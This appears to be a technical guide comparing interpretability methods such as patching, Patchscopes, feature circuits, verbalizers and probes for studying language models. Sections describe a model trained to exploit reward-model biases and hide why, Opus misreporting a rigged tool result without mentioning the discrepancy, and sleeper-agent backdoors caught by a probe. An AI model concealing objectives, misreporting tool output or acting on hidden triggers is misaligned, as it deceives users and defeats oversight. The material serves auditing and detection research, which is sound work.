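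A verbalizer could therefore have correctly reported the coming rhyme from the newline activation in all three models, although only Gemma relied on the information there. Ma and Rui traced most of Gemma's effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Path patching through those heads recovered about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

Feature-based studies also found differences between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that an SAE feature for words rhyming with "night" activates at the newline in Gemma 2 9B, where steering can change the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't activate there, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a transcoder circuit in Qwen3 14B that operates mostly near the end of the second line. Features that detect that the line is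 about to end make the model attend back to the end of the first line, and the circuit shows little planning before that.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no sign that they planned at the newline. Activating features for a new rhyme there usually put the new word at the start of the line and left the rhyme unchanged. The cause could be the dictionaries, or Jacopin's method of selecting features, which favoured ones that directly promote a word.

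Jacopin therefore also replaced the whole activation at the newline, at every layer, with the activation from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. A whole activation includes anything that the features miss, so this is better evidence that these models don't keep a usable plan there. Jacopin interprets the result as limiting how far the Haiku finding generalises, not as refuting it.

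### A tool result that the model ignored

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both approaches on a single response in which Opus 4.6 misreported a tool result. In an audit of the model, they had noticed that it sometimes ignored surprising output from its tools. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to run code, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

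The NLA explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers tested this with an attribution graph that estimates the effects of SAE features. The graph showed features for "ends with 91" at the original problem, which supports the claim that Opus had already computed the answer.

The graph also showed that Opus then attended to both its own answer and the tool's result, but more strongly to its own. An "ends in 92" feature was active at the tool's output, but the "ends in 91" feature outweighed it. The model had therefore processed the tool's result, though a reader of the NLA text alone might have thought it hadn't.

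The NLA text also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not as a plan to deceive the user. The arithmetic features in the graph don't show whether that interpretation is right. An NLA can leave things out as well as make them up, so the lack of earlier references to deception is only weak evidence against such a plan.

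One transcript can't show how often the two approaches would agree. A further test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and see whether Opus then reports 492. Even without that test, using both approaches was useful here because the text suggested a specific hypothesis about an unexplained response, and the graph provided evidence about the calculation that didn't depend on the verbalizer.

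### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Only one of the four comparisons, an auditing benchmark, has success rates for both kinds of tool. Its target is a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score responses during training. The target model first learned from synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. It then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

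Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the target. Depending on the condition, the agent could talk to the target, search its training data, inspect SAE features or read NLA explanations. To succeed, it had to establish that the target knew it was exploiting reward model biases, not just find the odd behaviours.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found an NLA explanation that described this as a known reward model bias.

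SAEs didn't reliably improve the win rate in any condition. They gave the agent features for individual behaviours, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. NLAs helped agents find the common cause but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

How much the NLA helped also depended on which training data the agent could search. It raised the win rate for agents that could search all of the data. Agents that could search only the first-stage data did well without it, because they searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

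The benchmark favours NLAs in several ways. Anthropic both developed NLAs and ran the test. The researchers also extended an earlier grading rubric because they thought it gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. They had reason to do so, since an auditor without training data can hardly cite a training document, and they calibrated the new rubric against 22 reports they had graded by hand. But a rubric that credits internal evidence suits NLAs, because NLA output can describe the connection to reward models in words.

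Both the NLA and the SAE were trained on general data that did not include the Oxford documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of them. The SAE had to learn its features from the general data alone. An auditor could also start an NLA from a copy of a real model, so this is a legitimate practical advantage, but it makes the result harder to interpret. An activation might encode only "chocolate in a recipe", and the NLA's verbalizer might then add the Oxford study from its own weights.

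Bricken and colleagues had already found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the Oxford documents. The new benchmark tested SAEs under conditions where they were known to struggle. Those conditions are realistic if the relevant data is rare or unavailable, but the result doesn't show that SAEs can't represent the hidden objective.

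The choice of layer mattered too. The researchers placed both tools just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model biases. NLAs at a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who knew nothing about the target might have chosen the later layer and missed the connection to reward models. Even with a well-chosen layer, the agents without training data failed at least 85% of the time.

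The SAE agents searched for and inspected features but did not trace circuits, so their results are little evidence of what a circuit analysis would have found. Lindsey and colleagues had already done a circuit analysis on the same kind of target, but they used a transcoder whose training data included the Oxford documents, and they knew about the hidden objective in advance. Their work therefore shows what a circuit can explain once a researcher knows what to look for, but not whether an auditor would have discovered the objective.

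A feature for the biases in the study was active in all 100 of the short conversations tested, but in only 1 of 100 when the input was just the user's text, without the conversation format. This fits the NLA results, in which references to reward models appeared most often at the token that introduces the assistant's turn. Both results suggest that the target model had come to associate the biases with its role as an assistant.

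The attribution graphs also showed how much the objective contributed to particular responses. The target model often added an extra verse about the task after writing a poem. This bias was described in its training data, but it was never trained to show it. Suppressing the features for reward model biases reduced the probability of starting this verse from about 48% to about 12%.

The graph for chocolate was more complicated. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the target answered "Chocolate", mostly because of features that respond to recipes in general and promote chocolate directly. The route through the hidden objective was weak, but pushing its features in the opposite direction still changed the answer to "vegetables". An NLA explanation that attributes the chocolate to reward model biases would identify a real cause but omit the stronger, direct link between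 recipes and chocolate that training had also produced.

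## Which method fits a given question?

In the chocolate example, the NLA explanation would be enough for a researcher who only wanted to know whether the model had linked its answer to reward model biases. A researcher who wanted to stop the recommendations would also need the attribution graph. The choice of method depends first on what the researcher wants to claim or change, and then on five practical matters.

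### Six criteria

A Patchscope supports claims about what information an activation contains, such as "a model can recover the user's profession from this activation". Component patching can show which parts of the model affect an output, as in "this head affects the choice of verb", but Barez and colleagues warn that a component with a strong effect may capture only a small part of the mechanism. Explaining the mechanism calls for a feature circuit.

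For edits, a lot depends on whether the researcher already knows what to change. A feature circuit can help find the target, as it did for SHIFT. If the target is already clear, a steering vector takes much less work. The researcher averages the activations on examples of the wanted behaviour, subtracts the average on unwanted examples, and adds a multiple of the result while the model runs:

v = average(h | wanted) − average(h | unwanted)

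h_new = h + αv

This method outscored its SAE counterpart on the language-steering benchmark. Steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to make them, so they also need testing on new inputs.

The second criterion is whether the researcher has a hypothesis, a prompt contrast and a metric. Component patching needs the contrast and the metric, so it can't be used if nobody can reduce a bad answer to something measurable, such as a choice between two words. A feature circuit also needs the metric but can do without the contrast. A Patchscope needs neither, but it does need a target prompt, and the wording of a specific one, such as "Is the user a doctor?", introduces a hypothesis.

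The choice also depends on how broad the question is. A Patchscope interprets one activation, and the result may not hold at the next token. Feature circuits suit a behaviour that recurs across a dataset, since averaging over many prompts removes the quirks of each one, so they are a poor choice for a single strange transcript, where an attribution graph fits better. With component patching, one pair of prompts is enough to find candidate components, but a general claim needs many pairs.

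All three methods have to read and overwrite activations, which rules out models available only through an ordinary API. Feature circuits also need SAEs for the model. The architecture can cause trouble even when the weights are public. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many small MLPs. Barez and colleagues point out that patching one layer may change which experts the later layers select. The measured effect then reflects both the patched information and the change in routing, so it's worth recording the selected experts in both runs.

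The fifth criterion, the resources each method needs, is easier to judge from the worked example below. The sixth is how the researcher would find out that the answer was wrong. A Patchscope can produce a fluent but false description, component patching can miss a component that has a backup, and the labels in a feature circuit can be wrong. Researchers can test for all of these errors, but not in every case. Someone with a single transcript and no metric can't confirm a Patchscope's description by patching, so they should make a weaker claim.

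| Criterion | Component patching | Patchscope | Sparse feature circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Location: this activation affects the output | Content: a model can recover this from the activation | Mechanism, or a target for an edit |
| Needed in advance | A prompt contrast and a metric | A target prompt, which can be open-ended | A dataset and a metric |
| Scope | One prompt pair to explore, many to generalise | One activation | A behaviour across many prompts |
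| Access | Weights | Weights | Weights and SAEs |
| Main cost | One run per component | Generating and judging texts | Obtaining SAEs and labelling features |
| Sign of a wrong answer | Noising everything else breaks the behaviour on new prompts | The answer stays the same with a mismatched activation | Editing the features doesn't have the predicted effect |

### Costs for a 32-layer model

Take a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads in each, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

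| Search | Work |
|---|---|
| Component patching on every head | 1,024 patched runs per prompt pair |
| Patchscope with every pair of source and target layers | 1,024 short generations per activation |
| Basic attribution patching on every feature | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, once the SAEs exist |

The 1,024 Patchscope generations take more work than the 1,024 patched runs. A patched run is one pass through a short prompt, and a program computes the score. A Patchscope generation of 20 tokens takes about 20 passes, although each pass after the first processes only one new token. Somebody then has to judge the texts, which takes almost three hours at ten seconds each.

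Both searches are easy to shorten. Fixing the target layer reduces the Patchscope search to 32 generations. Activation patching takes many fewer runs in the coarse-to-fine order that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend. In a seven-token sentence, patching the residual stream at every layer and position takes 224 runs. If the results point to four layers, testing the heads in those layers takes another 128, for a total of 352.

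Attribution patching appears to need far less computation than either. It uses two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, compared with 1,024. A researcher can get the same saving without features or SAEs by estimating the effects of all the heads in the same three passes, and then patching the top 30 exactly. In GPT-2 small, the top 30 would have included the head that attribution patching ranked 27th and exact patching ranked seventh.

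The three passes cover only the nodes of a feature circuit, and the edges need further backward passes. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, which is more accurate. With their set-up, a 32-layer model would need ten points at each of 97 stages, or 970 forward and backward passes per prompt pair, which removes the speed advantage over patching every head. A person then has to label the features.

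Training the dictionaries can take more compute than everything else combined. According to Barez and colleagues, cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours. Whether a feature circuit is practical therefore often depends on whether someone has already published dictionaries for the model.

### Which models have public dictionaries?

The most complete set of SAEs and transcoders is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which includes every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Its SAEs cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream, as in Marks and colleagues' work, although they read the attention output one step earlier. A researcher can therefore build a sparse feature circuit close to the original kind on a 27-billion-parameter model without training any SAEs.

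Other public sets are mostly transcoders for attribution graphs. The table covers Gemma Scope 2, the sets listed for Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library as of May 2026, and single-layer SAEs released that month.

| Model | Public dictionaries | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | SAEs at three places per layer; transcoders for every layer | Feature circuits and attribution graphs |
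| Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders | Attribution graphs |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer transcoders | Attribution graphs |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Cross-layer transcoders | Attribution graphs |
| Qwen 3 32B, Qwen 3.5 (2B, 9B, 27B), Olmo 3 32B | An SAE at one middle layer | Inspecting features at that layer only |

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also lists transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, and argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". That argument and the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found are reasons to try neurons before training a transcoder.

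The smaller models need little hardware. Gemma 2 2B runs on a free cloud GPU with 15 GB of memory. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, can generate graphs in the browser. For Gemma 3, circuit-tracer depends on slower software that its developers still call experimental.

Fewer verbalizers are available. Neuronpedia hosts two NLAs that Anthropic trained, one for Gemma 3 27B and one for Llama 3.3 70B, and each NLA reads a single layer. Patchscopes work with any open model that can follow the target prompt.

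A newly fine-tuned model won't be on these lists, but the model it was fine-tuned from might be. McDougall and colleagues made their SAEs for chat models by training the base models' SAEs further on chat responses, which was faster than training new ones from scratch. But researchers can't count on a set of SAEs like this for every new model. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team says it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

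It's also sensible to try a dictionary on a known mechanism first. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* did this for the mechanism GPT-2 uses to determine whether one number is greater than another. The cross-layer transcoder revealed interesting structure with little guidance, but there were hints that it broke the computation down differently from GPT-2 itself.

### When prompting or a probe is enough

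Many questions about a model concern only its behaviour. If a researcher wants to know whether mentioning a user's age changes the advice, they can change the age and compare a hundred replies. This works through an API and measures the behaviour directly. Even comparing two models may not require access to their activations. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model reads many pairs of responses and proposes how the two models differ. This method matched an SAE-based one on many measures and found more abstract differences. Prompting isn't enough when the model may conceal the answer, or when the question is about an intermediate step that never appears in the text.

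A linear probe suits a property that the researcher can name and label in advance, especially if the aim is to detect it in thousands of inputs. Once trained, the probe takes almost no compute to run because it only calculates a score, w · h + b.

Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues did not need a circuit to detect when a sleeper agent had been triggered. Sleeper agents are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular year. The detector used the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts, for instance with "yes" and "no" as the answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" None of these prompts contained the trigger, yet a triggered input scored higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. The researchers had built the backdoor themselves and suggest that it was unusually easy to separate,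 so a naturally occurring problem might be harder to detect.

High accuracy can also come from the probe's own capacity to learn. A control task tests for this by assigning random labels to the inputs and training a second probe on them:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A researcher learns very little from a probe that scores 90% and 85%. Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, and a poor score doesn't show that it's absent.

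To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activation and see whether the behaviour changes:

h_new = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing the direction changes the behaviour, the direction probably matters, unless removing it damaged something else. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may have another copy of the information.

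Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing any classifier built on SAE features with an ordinary probe given the same information. If the probe does as well, detection alone isn't a reason to use the SAE.

### What has the model inferred about a user?

Suppose someone asks a chat model about a drug's side effects and gets an answer full of clinical terms. A researcher wants to know what the model has inferred about the user by the last token before the reply. This question is about what the model represents at one token, so the first method to try is a Patchscope, or an activation oracle if one exists for the model.

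The researcher should fix the layers and the wording before seeing any results. An open question such as "Who is the user?" should come first, because if the model had taken the user for a pharmacist, a choice between "doctor" and "patient" would hide it. Agreement among repeated samples gives a measure of confidence, which Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp calibrated with only five labelled secret words.

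A forced choice can follow. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment that used an oracle at 25%, 50% and 75% of a model's depth to ask whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers put the options in both orders to offset a bias towards the more recent one, and averaged the results. For the user's profession, the score would be:

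score = ½ × (doctor's lead when listed first + doctor's lead when listed last)

Here the lead is the logit for "doctor" minus the logit for "patient". If "doctor" leads by 1.4 when listed last but trails by 1.0 when listed first, the score is only 0.2, so the order of the options explains most of the apparent preference.

The researcher must check the verbalizer by inserting a mismatched activation, such as one from a conversation in which the user mentions being a patient. If the verbalizer still outputs "doctor", it isn't getting the profession from the activation. The researcher should then drop the verbalizer and train a probe on conversations with users whose professions are known. A text-only reader should answer the same question for comparison.

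If the description passes, patching can test whether the inference shaped the reply. The researcher could insert the activation from the patient's conversation and see whether the model becomes more likely to write "kidney" than "renal". A lack of effect wouldn't rule out an influence, because later tokens can still attend to the user's own words.

### Which heads carry the subject's number?

For the athlete sentence, the researcher already has the twin prompt and the metric, and knows which information to look for. A Patchscope would add little, so component patching comes first.

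The researcher should first discard any sentence pairs on which the model gets the verb wrong. Patching the residual stream at each layer and position then shows the layers at which information about whether the noun is singular or plural moves from the noun to the final word. Only the attention heads in the layers around that transfer need to be tested individually, with both noising and denoising.

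Some heads that affect the verb may not carry grammatical number. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a head might only strengthen or weaken a signal that another head sends directly to the output. Path patching distinguishes such a head from one that passes the signal on.

If patching the whole residual stream restores the right verb but patching any single head does not, several heads may contribute to the effect, or normally inactive heads may compensate. The next step is to patch heads in groups, since the single-head results don't rule out a role for attention.

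The final check is the confirmatory test, which noises all the other heads at once on new sentences. A second contrast uses "The athlete that the manager likes", where the other noun is now singular but the correct verb after the clause is still "does". If a head carries only the subject's number, swapping its activation between this sentence and the original shouldn't affect the choice of verb. If the swap does affect it, the head may be tracking the nearest noun.

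None of this explains why the heads attend to "athlete". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents one type of graph for that, developed by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The graph includes attention features and shows which pairs of features make one position attend to another. So far, Neuronpedia offers it for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Which unintended cues does a classifier use?

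A feature circuit is the right first method when the researcher wants a list of the cues a model uses but doesn't know what they might be. Without knowing what to change, the researcher can't construct a pair of contrasting prompts. The circuit's nodes are enough for the list, so there's no need to work out how the features are connected. The training labels supply the metric, and setting features to zero replaces the second prompt, as in SHIFT.

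An hour spent testing changes to the text is still worthwhile before the feature analysis. Swapping "she" for "he", for example, shows whether the classifier responds to pronouns. These tests only find cues that somebody has thought of, so they can't replace that analysis.

If the most influential features are single-token ones from the embeddings, editing the text is simpler than editing the model. If error nodes account for most of the effect, the researcher can't identify the cues from the SAE features and needs better SAEs or different units, such as neurons.

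When deleting features, the researcher should leave the SAE error in place. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the edit as:

h_new = h + D(z_new − z)

Here z contains the feature strengths, z_new the edited strengths, and D the feature directions. Replacing h with an edited reconstruction would also remove the reconstruction error, so a change in the classifier's output might come from that removal rather than from the edit.

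To check the result, the researcher can rewrite some examples so that only the suspected cue changes. These rewrites should change the classifier's answers much less after the features are deleted than before. Deleting the same number of random features with similar strengths should not have the same effect. It also helps if the person judging the features doesn't know which cue the others suspect, a safeguard that SHIFT's own test lacked. Any examples that break the pattern, such as a few male nurses, are more useful for this check than for training.

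### Why did one transcript go wrong?

A researcher with no hypothesis should first check whether the mistake is repeatable. If it appears once in fifty reruns, it may be due as much to random sampling as to anything specific in the prompt. If it appears often, the researcher should keep shortening the transcript as long as the mistake persists. This sometimes reveals the cause, and it makes every later step less work.

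The first internal method to try is a verbalizer, applied to several tokens just before the mistake. An NLA is best if one exists, because it needs no question. Otherwise, the researcher can use an open-ended Patchscope. The researcher looks for a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens and adds information that isn't in the transcript.

It makes sense to limit the time spent on this step. NLAs helped agents in Anthropic's own audit, but Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles have not clearly helped interpretability agents.

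If the problem appeared after fine-tuning, comparing the fine-tuned model with the original may work better. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested several tools on models with emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour caused by training on narrow data. ADL, a method that uses the difference between the two models' activations and needs no training, did better on average than oracles or NLAs. The NLAs came within half a grade point of the oracles and scored well above an agent that could only talk to the model.

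If the descriptions just repeat the transcript or vary from token to token, the researcher should move on to an attribution graph for the token where the mistake begins. A feature's absence from that graph is weak evidence that it played no role, because circuit-tracer by default includes at most 7,500 features and then prunes the graph to the nodes that account for 80% of the influence. Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much of the model an analysis covered, as in "no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of scores".

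An explanation from either method needs support from an intervention, such as suppressing the "ends in 91" features in the ignored-tool-result case. The researcher should also test the explanation on a few similar transcripts before assuming it applies beyond the original one.

### A staged procedure

When the researcher has a puzzling behaviour but no clear idea of its cause, the cheapest order is usually to decode, then patch, and build a feature circuit only if necessary:

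1. **Test the behaviour from outside.** Rerun the prompt, edit it, and ask a strong model to answer the question from the text alone. Stop if the question is only about what the model does.
2. **Decode to form a hypothesis.** Use two or three layers and neutral wordings chosen in advance. Stop if the claim is about content and the answer changes appropriately with a mismatched activation. If the wordings produce unrelated answers, drop the description instead of searching for a layer that gives a better one.
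3. **Patch to test relevance.** Turn the description into a prompt contrast and patch in both directions. Stop if the claim is about location, or only about whether the information matters. If neighbouring tokens and groups of components have no effect either, treat the hypothesis as unsupported and return to step 2 once at most.
4. **Build a feature circuit** if the aim is to explain the mechanism or edit it, and if suitable dictionaries exist or the question justifies training them. Stop when the features correctly predict the effect of an intervention on new prompts. Give up if error nodes carry most of the effect, or if the edits work no better than random ones.

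These limits are judgement calls, and nobody has tested them as a set. They are meant to prevent researchers from trying pairs of layers until one fits, because with 1,024 pairs to choose from, one usually will.

The order is wrong for two of the four questions above. The question about heads should start with activation patching, because the hypothesis and contrast already exist. The question about the classifier should start with sparse feature circuits, because the goal is to find cues nobody has thought to ask about.

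The procedure can also stop too early. In the Dallas example, a Patchscope and a patch could correctly confirm the "Texas" step, and the researcher would stop at step 3 without discovering the shortcut to "Austin". A successful patch is therefore not enough to support a claim about the whole mechanism.

A wrong description can appear to pass the patching test. Suppose the verbalizer's output describes the user as a doctor, but the model was responding to the clinical style of the question. Patching in an activation from a patient's plainly worded question would change both the profession and the style, so the reply would become plainer and seem to confirm the description. A better contrast would use a doctor who writes plainly and a patient who writes in clinical terms. If the reply follows the style of the question instead of the user's profession, the description was wrong.
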